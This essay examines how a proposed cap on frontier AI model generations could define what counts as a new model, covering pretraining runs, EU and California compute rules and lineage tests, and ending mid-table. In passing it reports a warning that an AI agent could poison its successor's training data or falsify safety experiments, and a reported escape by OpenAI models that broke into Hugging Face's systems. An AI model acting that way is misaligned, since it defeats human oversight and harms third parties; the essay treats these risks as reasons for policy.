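# What should count as a new frontier AI model under a limit on how often models may be replaced

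## What a succession cap is and why it needs a counted event

A succession cap limits how many new model generations an AI developer may produce in a given period. It is one of several ideas for slowing AI development without halting it, an approach people in the field call "pacing". The cap would apply to frontier models, the most capable models of their day. Only a few companies build these, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. As of early December 2026, no succession cap is in force, by law or by agreement between companies.

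Drafting a succession cap is hard because developers alter their models all the time. A limit on new models can't be applied until someone decides which alterations make a model new.

### How a developer makes a frontier model

A language model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which determine its output for any input. Developers set the weights by training the model. The first and usually largest stage of training is pretraining, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text in a huge body of data while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. For a frontier model, this stage can occupy many thousands of chips for months. Pretraining produces a base model, which has broad abilities but is awkward to use because it only continues whatever text it receives.

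Post-training is all the training that comes after pretraining. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the base model on a smaller, selected set of examples, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training strengthens whatever led to high scores. During both stages the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at one moment. Checkpoints allow training to resume after a hardware failure, and staff also choose the version they will use from among them.

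Internal deployment begins when people inside the company start using a model for work, such as writing code or running AI experiments. Release means making it available to outsiders. Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a US policy institute, wrote in 2026 that AI companies appear to use their best models internally for weeks to months before the public gets them. Some models are never released. After releasing a model, the developer often continues training it and replaces the weights without changing the name.

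No single event in this process marks the arrival of a new model. Developers can build several products from one base model, and a product can change a good deal while it is in use.

### The parts of a cap

A succession cap limits how many times a counted event may happen in a given period. In the cap "no more than two pretraining runs in any twelve months", the counted event is a pretraining run. All versions of a model between one counted event and the next belong to the same generation, so under this cap a developer could post-train and release as many versions of one base model as it liked.

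A cap's period and maximum number are easy to specify, but they interact. A minimum interval between models is a cap with a maximum of one per period. A limit of four a year and a limit of one every thirteen weeks allow the same yearly total, but under the yearly limit a developer could release all four models in March, leaving little time to study each one before the next.

### Why anyone would want one

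AI models now do much of the work of building their successors. In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The evidence on whether this speeds up progress is more recent. Fist and Khan noted that in August an independent index of AI capabilities still showed no recent acceleration. In November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published findings that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help, as reported in The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

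Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* that an AI agent with goals its developers never intended could slip harmful material into the next model's training data, or falsify the experiments meant to show that the next model is safe. Even without sabotage, capabilities may improve so quickly that testing, safeguards and government responses fall behind, which they call adaptation lag. A group of international scientists had proposed in 2024 that no AI system should improve itself or other systems without explicit human approval, but Clymer and colleagues point out that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear. A succession cap would not supply those criteria, but it would give people time to study a model, and their approval is worth little without that study.

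Suppose a full review takes six weeks and one team does the reviews one after another. Since 52 / 6 ≈ 8.7, the team can finish at most eight reviews a year. Six weeks is an illustrative figure. A 60-day review would allow six a year, and a 90-day review would allow four.

With more teams, more models could be reviewed, but no single review would be shorter. Suppose a developer produces a new model every day and each review takes six weeks. Forty-two teams could keep up, since one would come free each day. But by the time a team finished reviewing a model, the developer would have built about forty more, perhaps with that model's help. If people are to examine each model before it helps build the next, the gap between models has to be at least as long as one review, however many reviewers there are. That is the strongest reason to limit succession itself instead of just hiring more examiners.

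### The pacing debate of 2026

The idea of slowing AI by agreement moved from outside critics to AI companies' own staff in the summer of 2026. On July 28, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models, one an unreleased research prototype, had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

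The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and they named no mechanism. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reprinted the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thought this restraint made so many signatures possible. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement.

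The policy analyst Samuel Hammond came closer to a succession cap, in remarks that Mowshowitz quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. Hammond argues that human slowness used to space out new models without anyone planning it. People had to design the experiments, write the code and check the results, which gave researchers time to probe the latest model and everyone else time to adapt. Once AI does all of that work, the spacing disappears. Hammond expects that a jump in capability that recently took OpenAI three to six months would then come at least every 24 hours. He suggests creating artificial "buffers" between capability steps through an industry agreement, with narrow exemptions from antitrust law and a protocol for coordinated delays.

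Hammond also used a simple linear regression on release dates to predict roughly one new frontier model a day by January 2027. *The Release Clock* (2026), a newsletter piece that tallies flagship releases across the major labs, projects daily releases only by 2029. It gives an average gap between releases of 38 days in 2023, 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 8 so far in 2026. The choice of curve may explain most of the disagreement. A straight line through those four averages drops by about ten and a half days a year and reaches a one-day gap around the turn of 2027, close to Hammond's date. About five weeks later it reaches zero and then goes negative, which is impossible. A curve that falls by a steady percentage each year reaches one day around 2029 or 2030. The slower forecast looks more believable, but even at the current rate of one model every eight days, reviewing every release takes six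 teams if each review lasts six weeks.

Hammond added that by the time models arrive daily, most new ones will probably be private by default. If that is right, release dates will become less and less useful for measuring how fast models replace one another.

*What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes the most fully specified limit of this kind, a minimum gap between one lab's frontier releases. The gap would start at, say, two weeks and grow by two weeks after each release until it reached a negotiated ceiling of perhaps 12 or 24 weeks. A frontier release is the first public deployment of a model above an agreed threshold of capability or of computation used in training. Patches and minor product updates do not count.

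The schedule starts gently, with gaps of 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 weeks. These add up to 42 weeks, so a lab could still make six qualifying releases in the first year after the one that starts the clock. A six-week review would fit between releases only from the third gap onwards. In the long run, a 12-week ceiling allows about four releases a year and a 24-week ceiling about two, but the gap takes more than two and a half years to reach 24 weeks. The post defends the gentle start by comparison with nuclear arms control, where rivals accepted phased limits more readily than sudden stops. It also points out that anyone can check a release date. The definition is weak because someone still has to set the threshold, and the gap doesn't limit a model that stays inside the company.

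The nearest thing to a cap in practice is a voluntary rule that Anthropic announced on November 30, 2026. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it to make later models more capable. Staff may still use the model for safety and security during the wait, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay that announced the rule, lists a legal speed limit on AI improving AI as one of five principles for legislation. Amodei envisions a longer waiting period for that law, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

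A waiting period differs from a succession cap because it delays one use of each new model without limiting how many models a developer may train. Critics also doubt that it delays much. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, multiplied 14 days by an assumed six generations and got 84 days of extra time before humans lose control of AI. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a published model of AI takeoff and found that a 60-day wait postpones superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days, because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. A succession cap would have the same weakness, since developers would keep using the latest permitted model to work on its successor throughout the gap. The cap's value depends less on how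 much time it adds than on whether people use the gap to examine the model doing that work.

Other proposals limit AI research instead. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* includes a rule that companies may do AI research only with models trained at least nine months earlier. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would cap the share of computing power that goes to capabilities research, which doesn't require counting generations. None of these is binding either. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, observed in August that no formal agreement to pause or slow AI existed, and Anthropic's promise in November bound only Anthropic.

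### The objection that whoever slows down loses

The usual objection to slowing down is that, although everyone might be safer if every lab slowed together, a lab or country that slows alone risks losing customers, investors and strategic position to those that do not. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei's essay as saying that US frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". By Parekh's account of the same essay, they are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. A company that held each new model back for a six-week review while its rivals did not could use up a lead of a few months within two or three generations.

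Supporters reply that this is an argument against slowing down unilaterally, and that they want a rule that applies to everyone at once. The experts Nolan spoke to described government-backed oversight that could verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same terms. The AI Futures Project argues that even a purely domestic US limit would slow Chinese developers, because they train on the outputs of US models and may steal US algorithms and weights, so a slower US frontier would leave them less to copy. Amodei would pair the limits with tighter export controls.

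The reply seems sound for the American companies but only partly sound for China. A rival with less to copy can still do its own research, so without an international agreement, the US lead limits how much review time a domestic cap can allow. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, denies that the labs face a prisoner's dilemma. He argues that the situation is dangerous enough to make stopping rational, and that one lab stopping makes it easier for the others to stop.

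Another objection is that slower AI development could slow medicine and economic growth. Fist and Khan answer that limits on automated AI research need not slow innovation overall, because companies could move staff and computing power into spreading existing AI more widely and defending against its misuse. That depends on where the freed resources go, which a succession cap alone would not determine.

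A common rule can answer the competitive objection only if each company can trust its rivals to count the same thing it does.

### Five tests for a counted event

People currently count different things as a new model. Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that no one knows what pacing means or how to implement it, and the figures already quoted support this. *The Release Clock* counts a new flagship model every eight days, or about 46 a year. The LessWrong post puts the interval between frontier models at four to six weeks, which makes nine to thirteen a year. Hammond's measure, a substantial jump in capability at one company, came every three to six months, or two to four times a year. These figures differ partly because they cover different numbers of companies, but also because they use different definitions of a new model. A cap of four a year could block most of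 a developer's planned releases under one definition and none under another.

Anthropic's waiting period has the same gap. It applies to a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", and for now Anthropic decides which models qualify.

Five questions help to sort good candidates for the counted event from bad ones.

1. Does the event track what reviewers need to examine? It should occur when a model's abilities or aims have changed enough that the last full review no longer describes it. If it occurs at other times, reviewers spend weeks on a model they already know. If it fails to occur when it should, an unexamined model goes to work on its successor.

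2. Can outsiders observe it? Anyone can note a release date. A training run or a first internal use happens on the company's own machines, so a regulator would need records, auditors or both.

3. Do people learn of it early enough to act? A developer has to know that it is about to spend a unit of its allowance before it commits months of computing time, and reviewers have to know before the model starts doing research. An event that shows up only in hindsight permits penalties but no examination beforehand.

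4. Does it leave routine fixes alone? Developers patch security holes and correct bad behaviour continually. If a patch costs as much of the allowance as a new model, the cap gives a company a reason to leave the fault in place.

5. Can a developer avoid it on paper? A company might keep an old name on a new model, split one training run into two smaller ones, or stop just below a threshold. A definition fails this test when such a step changes the count and leaves the model as capable as before.

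## Counting fresh pretraining runs

One option is to count the start of each large pretraining run. Each new base model then begins a generation, which includes all later work on that model.

### The European Union's lifecycle rule

The fullest legal version of this definition comes from the EU. Its AI Act places duties on companies that supply general-purpose models, meaning models that can do a wide range of tasks. The European Commission, which enforces those duties, interprets them in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Under paragraph 23, a model's lifecycle begins at the start of the "large pre-training run". Any later development by the same company, before or after the model goes on the market, belongs to that lifecycle and creates no new model. Footnote 5 defines the large run as the foundational one, which uses a large amount of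 data to build general capabilities. Smaller experimental runs may come before it, and fine-tuning may follow. *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the draft and final texts by the law firm Orrick, concludes that a company's own later work is "never a new model".

The Commission says it chose a broad definition because developers make models out of other models, in loops, which makes it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. Developers distil models (train one on another's outputs), quantise them (store the weights less precisely so that the model costs less to run) and merge the weights of several into one. The broad definition also suits the Act, which requires companies with the most advanced models to assess and reduce serious risks throughout a model's lifecycle and to protect the model from theft. Under this definition, those duties still apply after every later change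 to the model.

An equally broad definition of "the same model" would have the opposite effect in a succession cap. Under the AI Act, it keeps an update under supervision, whereas under a cap it would let the developer make the update without counting it as a replacement. The Commission did not have to decide how much a model may change before people should examine it afresh, because its rules already require continuous assessment. A cap that copied paragraph 23 without that requirement would allow extensive changes without requiring a new assessment.

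The AI Office's earlier *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, which opened in April 2025, proposed a stricter test. It separated "distinct models" from "model versions". Another large pretraining run by the same company produced a distinct model, and so did a large enough modification of an existing model. The threshold for modifications was a third of the compute that brings a model under the relevant rules. All other variants built on the same pretraining run were versions. The July text dropped the compute test for a company's own changes and kept one only for those who modify someone else's model. The April consultation also warned that the focus on the large pretraining run was "especially likely to change" as the technology developed.

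The lifecycle rule seems not to have changed so far. In May 2026 the Commission's publication page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), still listed only the text of 18 July 2025. *EU AI Act News* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, dates the guidelines to 2026. The year is probably a slip rather than a sign of a new edition, because the briefing gives the same day and month as the 2025 text and the same basic compute threshold. The briefing also summarises the amendments to the AI Act that took effect in July 2026, and none of those it lists affects the lifecycle rule.

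The guidelines set out how the Commission will enforce the Act, but they don't bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and the AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

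### What a pretraining count gets right

Pretraining a frontier model is so expensive that companies do it rarely and plan it well ahead. EU law already relies on that planning. Lawmakers reasoned in the AI Act's preamble that companies allocate their computing power in advance, so they can tell before training ends whether a model will cross the Act's compute threshold. The European Commission therefore expects a company to estimate its total training compute before the large run starts. If the estimate exceeds 10²⁵ operations, the company must notify the Commission within two weeks.

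A succession cap could count the run at the same moment. The developer would declare the run and use one unit of its allowance before committing the money, and reviewers would have months to prepare.

Outsiders also have some chance of noticing an undeclared pretraining run. A training job of that size leaves traces in a data centre's electricity use, network traffic and job logs, and a company that rents out the chips will know they are in use. But large-scale reinforcement learning can also occupy many chips for a long time, so an inspector might establish that a huge training job took place but need the developer's own records to tell whether it was pretraining.

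Routine repairs use up none of the allowance, because they involve no pretraining.

The drawback is that a model can change a great deal between counted events. Even a small amount of further training can matter. In *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), lawyers report seeing institutions fine-tune open-weight models, which anyone can download, and quickly make a material difference to what the models could do. The amount of extra data was not especially large, and the compute was nowhere near a third of the original. A count of pretraining runs would not include any of those changes.

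Counting fresh pretraining runs would also change how developers work. If a company could pretrain only twice a year, it would have a reason to make each run as large as possible and put the rest of its effort into post-training. Reviewers would then face bigger jumps between generations and more unexamined changes within each one.

### Runs that start from old weights

A conventional pretraining run starts from random weights, but a developer can instead load an earlier model's weights and train on a huge body of new text. The Commission's footnote defines the large pretraining run by its size and purpose and doesn't mention the starting weights, so a huge run from old weights fits the definition of a new large pretraining run. It also fits the phrase "subsequent development", which would make it part of the old model.

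Developers already build some smaller models from larger ones. Llama 3.2-3B had a new name and version number, but Meta did not train it from scratch. Meta pruned Llama 3.1-8B, cutting out parts of the network, and used what was left as the starting point for the smaller model. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, traced each layer of the smaller model to the layer it came from.

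Continued pretraining, in which a developer resumes pretraining on more text after the original run has finished, makes it even harder to decide what counts as a fresh run. By Zhu and colleagues' count, Llemma, a mathematics model descended from Meta's Llama 2, was trained on 750 billion more tokens (fragments of text) than Llama 2, or 37.5% of the number used to train Llama 2 itself. If a developer pauses a run for six months and then resumes it with new data, it could describe the result as one run or two.

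A developer can also enlarge a network without losing what it has learned. Suppose part of a network computes

z = W₂ σ(W₁x),

where x is the input, W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, and σ is a fixed function applied to each number. The developer adds rows of random numbers, R, to W₁ and matching columns of zeros to W₂. The enlarged part computes

z = W₂ σ(W₁x) + 0 · σ(Rx),

which is exactly the old output. The larger network begins with all the abilities of the smaller one, and further training replaces the zeros with useful values. The architecture is new, yet no run started from scratch.

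Developers can merge two models without a training run. The simplest method averages the models' corresponding weights, which takes almost no compute. This works mainly when both models descend from the same base model, and the result can combine abilities of both. Developers can also reuse whole layers in a different design. Zhu and colleagues found layers of Mistral-7B in StripedHyena-7B, which has another architecture. A definition based on fresh weights would need to specify how much of such a model must be fresh.

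In distillation, a new model (the student) learns by imitating the outputs of an older one (the teacher). The student can start from random weights, which would make it a fresh model, but its abilities and perhaps some of its faults come from the teacher. Since the Commission lists distillation among the techniques for developing a single model, a company could argue that even a student trained from scratch belongs to the teacher's lifecycle. But a rule that counted every student as new would count too many, because many students are small, cheap copies that are weaker than a teacher people have already reviewed.

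### OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five, which played the five-on-five video game Dota 2, is the best historical case of a system that kept its weights through many redesigns. It learned through reinforcement learning, by playing against itself, and had no pretraining on text. But its developers faced the same choice between restarting training and continuing from existing weights.

Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) describe the project in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Over ten months they changed the network's size, the information it received and the parts of the game it had to handle, while the game's publisher kept releasing new versions. Retraining from scratch each time would have cost too much, so they carried the weights over after each change using a set of techniques they called "surgery", which included the method of adding zeros described above. They performed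 more than twenty surgeries, about one every two weeks. Training used roughly 770 petaflop/s-days, or about 6.7 × 10²² operations.

In August 2018, OpenAI Five lost to professional players at the Dota 2 world championship. In April 2019, it beat OG, the reigning world champions. OpenAI's blog post *How to Train Your OpenAI Five* (2019) reports that the April version won 99.9% of its games against the August one, although the comparison used a newer edition of the game, which favoured the later version. If only fresh training runs counted, both versions would belong to the same generation, even though reviewers of the August version would have learned little about the one that beat OG.

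The team also trained a second system, Rerun, from scratch using the final design. Rerun took two months and 150 petaflop/s-days, about a fifth of the original's compute, and won more than 98% of its games against OpenAI Five. The team estimated that restarting after each of twenty major surgeries would have lengthened the project from 10 months to 40. Reusing the weights avoided that delay but produced a weaker system than training from scratch with the final design.

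Rerun's result is mildly encouraging for a succession cap, since a developer that avoids fresh starts to escape the count may end up with a worse model. But I don't think drafters should rely on it, because Rerun benefited from what the team had learned over ten months, and the loss in performance from avoiding a fresh start may be much smaller in a language model than in a game-playing network from 2019.

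### Two ways to comply on paper

The easiest way around a limit on pretraining runs is to avoid starting another run that the rule treats as new. A developer could declare one modest pretraining run of 10²⁴ operations, then enlarge the model three times, training it with 10²⁵, 10²⁶ and finally 10²⁷ operations, and describe each later stage as continued pretraining. The declared run would make up less than a thousandth of the total compute. Under the Commission's wording, the developer has a good argument that all four stages belong to one lifecycle, so they would count as one generation under a cap with the same wording.

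A developer could also keep a single pretraining run going for years, adding data, chips and layers. Every few weeks it would copy a checkpoint, post-train the copy and deploy it. Developers usually make smaller adjustments to the weights towards the end of a run, which helps the model reach its best performance, but they can do this on the copy while the main run continues. The count would stay at one, even if the models copied in the first and third years had little in common.

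A developer could use either scheme without lying. A drafter could block the first by counting every sufficiently large run, whatever weights it starts from, and the second by treating a run as new after a fixed number of months or operations. Both fixes count the amount of training instead of fresh starts, which makes it hard to see why only pretraining should count.

### What tests of lineage can establish

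A developer might also train a new base model from random weights and falsely present it as an update to the old one. Researchers have developed statistical tests that could help expose this.

Zhu and colleagues test whether two models began from independent random weights. Their first test relies on the fact that shuffling a network's hidden units (its internal computing elements), along with their connections, doesn't change what the network computes. If two models are unrelated, the first should resemble the second no more closely than a shuffled copy of the first does. The researchers make many shuffled copies and rank the original among them by how closely each resembles the second model. With T copies, the smallest possible p-value (the probability that unrelated models would resemble each other at least this closely) is 1/(T + 1), so 99 copies can give a p-value no lower than 0.01.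 To avoid making huge numbers of copies, they also devised a faster version that pairs up the most similar units in the two models and checks whether the pairs fall in the same order.

The test gave extremely small p-values for all 69 related pairs among the 210 pairs formed by 21 open-weight models with the Llama 2 architecture. These included the pairs involving Llemma, despite its 750 billion extra tokens of training. Under the test's assumptions, the false alarm rate equals the threshold the examiner chooses, so a 1% threshold would produce one or two false alarms on average among the 141 unrelated pairs.

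Shuffling a model's units after training can defeat this test, so Zhu and colleagues built a second one that lines up the two models' units before measuring their similarity. The second test works across different architectures and still detected related models after the researchers retrained whole layers from scratch. It offers no mathematical guarantee about false alarms, but its results on the 141 unrelated pairs looked much as valid p-values should.

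An examiner without access to the weights has to work from a model's outputs. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, give two models the same T random prompts and calculate how often their first output token matches:

μ = (number of matching first tokens) / T.

A high μ proves little by itself, because unrelated models often match too. Nikolić and colleagues therefore compare it with the match rates for a set of unrelated control models, and conclude that one model derives from the other only if their similarity is significantly higher than that of every control. On more than 600 models, the test had 90–95% precision and 80–90% recall, meaning that 5–10% of its findings of descent were wrong and it missed 10–20% of the true descendants. The largest of these models had 4 billion weights, far fewer than a frontier model. The researchers also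 warn that heavy fine-tuning can hide a relationship, and that they evaluated the method mainly against people who were not trying to evade it. Given these error rates, the test's result could justify an inspection but would hardly justify a penalty.

Both groups had in mind people who hide a relationship between models, such as a company that copies another's model in breach of its licence. A developer trying to evade a succession cap would instead want to fake a relationship. The first test by Zhu and colleagues looks for units in matching order, so a developer could train a new model from scratch and then rearrange its units to line up with the old model's, which would make the two look related. The second test should be harder to fool this way because it lines up the units itself, but a regulator would want someone to try fooling it before relying on it.

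If a developer started from old weights and then trained with a thousand times the original compute, a perfect lineage test would correctly identify the models as related, but it would not show whether the last review still describes the new one. The weight tests also don't cover distillation, since Zhu and colleagues define a student with its own random starting weights as independent of its teacher. Lineage tests are useful for checking a developer's records, but a regulator would still need those records to know how much training took place and which models' outputs went into it.

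### Counting the start or the end

A rule that counts pretraining runs must specify whether a run counts when it starts or when it finishes. Counting it at the start gives everyone notice, as the EU's notification rule does, but there is no model to examine yet, and some runs fail. A hardware fault could use up half a year's allowance if failed runs still count. If the developer instead regains the allowance after a failure, it could start several runs, keep the most promising and declare the others failures.

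Spacing out the starts of pretraining runs also doesn't prevent them from finishing at the same time. Suppose a developer begins a ten-month run on January 1 and a four-month run on July 1. Both would finish at the end of October, so a single review team would have two new base models to examine at once.

If a pretraining run counts when it ends, reviewers receive a finished base model, and the rule can set a minimum gap before the next one. But the developer decides when a run has ended, and it can put a checkpoint to use long before then. The run also counts only after the company has spent heavily on the model, so a company that finds its allowance used up will press hard for an exception.

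It would be better to use both the start and end dates of a run. The developer would use its unit when the run starts, and would get it back after a failed run only if it deleted the weights under supervision. The required gap between models would be measured between the ends of runs, and a run would count as ended as soon as anyone used one of its checkpoints for anything except testing. This would deal with the bunching of finished models and with runs that never end, but it would not catch a developer that keeps retraining the same base model.

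## Counting large post-training updates by their compute

To catch a developer that keeps retraining one base model, a cap could count an update as a new model once the update's training compute passes a set share of the original model's. The EU already has a rule of this kind for companies that modify someone else's model, with the share set at one third.

### The one-third rule

Under the AI Act, a company that changes another company's model can become legally responsible for the result, as if it had built the model. The European Commission calls such a company a downstream modifier. It thinks a modifier should become responsible only when the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models). Because such differences are hard to measure, the Commission uses compute as an indicator.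 A modifier becomes responsible if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

The Commission based the figure on its expectation that a change of this size will alter the model's risks in ways the original developer could not reasonably foresee. It cites no experiment showing that a third is a better threshold than a quarter or a half. It also acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications were large enough to qualify.

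The Commission set the threshold as a share of the original training compute, rather than a fixed amount, because larger models take more compute to retrain. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the amount of data, so training a model with ten times the weights on the same data takes ten times the compute. Under the Commission's rule, retraining reaches the threshold at about a third of the original amount of data, whatever the model's size.

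A modifier who doesn't know the original model's compute and can't estimate it uses a fixed threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, this is a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. If the original took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, the fixed threshold is thirty times lower than the usual one. A succession cap could apply a similar rule to developers with poor records, which would give them a reason to keep better ones.

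The lifecycle rule exempts a developer's own updates. The Commission's concern about unforeseen changes in risk is weaker for these updates, since a developer knows its own model better than an outsider does. But outside reviewers lack that knowledge, so a cap meant to help them has good reason to apply the compute threshold to the developer's updates too.

### How the EU adds up compute

For a typical large language model, the Commission accepts the approximation

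C ≈ 6PD,

where C is the training compute, P is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The 6 consists of about two operations per weight to process a token and four more to work out how to adjust the weights. A model with a trillion weights and 50 trillion tokens of training data therefore takes about 6 × 10¹² × (5 × 10¹³) = 3 × 10²⁶ operations.

A developer can also work from its hardware, using

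C = N × L × H × U,

where N is the number of chips, L is the training time in seconds, H is each chip's peak speed and U is the fraction of that speed the chips achieve. An update of 0.8 × 10²⁶ operations would occupy 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for about 23 days at 40% of a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission, put typical utilisation between 20% and 60%. Across that range, the same job would take anywhere from 15 to 46 days. They also compared 23 pairs of estimates and found that the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average.

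For the most advanced models, the Commission wants developers to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including fine-tuning. This includes the compute used to generate private synthetic data, which is training material produced by a model. If a model writes 100 answers and the developer trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. A developer that merges the weights of several models must also include the compute that went into those weights.

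In reinforcement learning, counting the discarded answers makes a large difference to the compute total. Writing a token takes about two operations per weight, and training on it takes about six. If the same model writes 100 answers of equal length and learns from ten, writing takes 200 units of compute and training takes 60, so counting only the training would miss 77% of the total. Erben and colleagues describe a more extreme case. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10¹³ operations to generate each practice move and about 10¹¹ to learn from it.

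Developers may leave out safety tests and other evaluations, as well as experiments that improve the model only through what the staff learn from them. They may also leave out publicly accessible synthetic data, the training of reward models (separate models that grade answers during reinforcement learning) and the training of the parent model in distillation.

The reported total must be accurate to within 30%, in the developer's best judgement. The Commission allows this margin partly because developers often have to estimate before training ends. Such an error matters little at the AI Act's main threshold of 10²⁵ operations because, as Erben and colleagues point out, thresholds of this kind are meant to separate models by factors of ten. It matters much more for a threshold set at one third of a known amount of compute.

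### What California counts

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies.

California thus counts the compute from a developer's updates along with the original run, but only to decide whether a model is a frontier model. A model whose pretraining took 3 × 10²⁶ operations is a frontier model from the start, so no amount of later training changes its status. SB 53 does require a new transparency report before a developer deploys a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model, but it leaves large developers to explain how they decide what is substantial.

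An earlier California bill, SB 1047, had a separate threshold for updates, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) explain in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* that the bill would have treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a separate covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. That threshold would not have risen with the size of the original model.

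SB 53's definition may change soon, because California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update it by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. The law, included in AGORA's online archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), directs the department to consider whether developers can tell before training that a model will qualify and whether outsiders can verify that it does. A good counted event has to meet the same two requirements.

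### Four updates to one model

Suppose a developer trains a base model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and then makes four updates of 0.8 × 10²⁶ each. Each update uses about 27% of the original compute, which is below the one-third threshold, so none counts on its own. Together they use 3.2 × 10²⁶ operations, more than pretraining did.

A cap could deal with this by keeping a running total of compute. The first update brings the total to 0.8 × 10²⁶. The second brings it to 1.6 × 10²⁶, which is above the threshold, so the second update counts as a new model and the total resets to zero. The same happens with the third and fourth updates, so the fourth also counts.

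Resetting the total to zero makes more sense than carrying forward the 0.6 × 10²⁶ by which the second update overshot the line. Carrying it forward would make the third update count as well, even though reviewers who examine the model after the second update already see the effects of all the training so far, including the excess. The reset only works if they do examine that version, so the total should run from the last reviewed model, the version people last examined in full.

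Drafters must also decide whether the threshold changes over time. If it is always a third of the original pretraining compute, it stays at 1.0 × 10²⁶. If it is a third of all compute used up to the last counted event, the second generation starts from 4.6 × 10²⁶ and the threshold rises to about 1.53 × 10²⁶. The fourth update still counts under this higher threshold, but only narrowly.

With a moving line, each generation's total compute is at least a third larger than the previous one's. Since (4/3)⁸ ≈ 10, a developer would need about eight counted events to multiply a model's total compute by ten. Erben and colleagues report that the training compute of notable models grew four- to five-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. A developer that kept this pace by retraining a single model would use about five units of its allowance a year, fewer than the eight reviews one team could complete at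 six weeks each.

The EU's 30% error margin could change this count. An update reported at 0.8 × 10²⁶ may have taken 1.04 × 10²⁶, which is above the threshold by itself, and in that case all four updates should count. The figure for the original model is uncertain too. If the original took 30% less compute than the developer reported, and the update took 30% more, the update's compute was about 50% of the original's instead of 27%.

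A cap needn't rely on forecasts, though. The developer could declare a compute budget before each update, then report the compute it actually used, based on its chip logs and both of the EU's formulas. If regulators counted every update whose highest plausible figure exceeded the threshold, the developer would have a reason to measure carefully.

Ordinary fixes would add little to the total. Fine-tuning typically uses less than 1% as much compute as pretraining, and sometimes less than 0.01%, according to Pistillo and Villalobos. If each fix used 0.1%, a developer could make more than 330 before the total reached a third of pretraining compute. A fix would eventually push the total over that limit, but the developer could predict this and arrange a review in advance.

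Pistillo and Villalobos propose a lower line of 15%, for a slightly different purpose. They wanted to decide when fine-tuning should count towards a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations in a US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. They started from scaling laws, the regularities that link a model's compute to its prediction error. If the error is proportional to C^(−0.15), a 2% reduction, which they took as the smallest they could reliably tell from noise, requires

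0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

times the original compute, or 14.4% more. They rounded this up to 15%. They would apply it to fine-tuning "in one instance or in the aggregate", so that splitting an update gains the developer nothing.

By the same formula, a third more compute reduces the error by about 4%, so the EU's threshold allows roughly twice the smallest detectable change. But the formula describes pretraining, and reinforcement learning may follow a different curve. Neither percentage measures how much an update changes what a model can do.

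The table applies each line to the four updates.

| Rule | Line in this example | Updates that count |
|---|---|---|
| One third of the original, each update taken singly | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | None |
| One third of the original, running total with a reset | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | Second and fourth |
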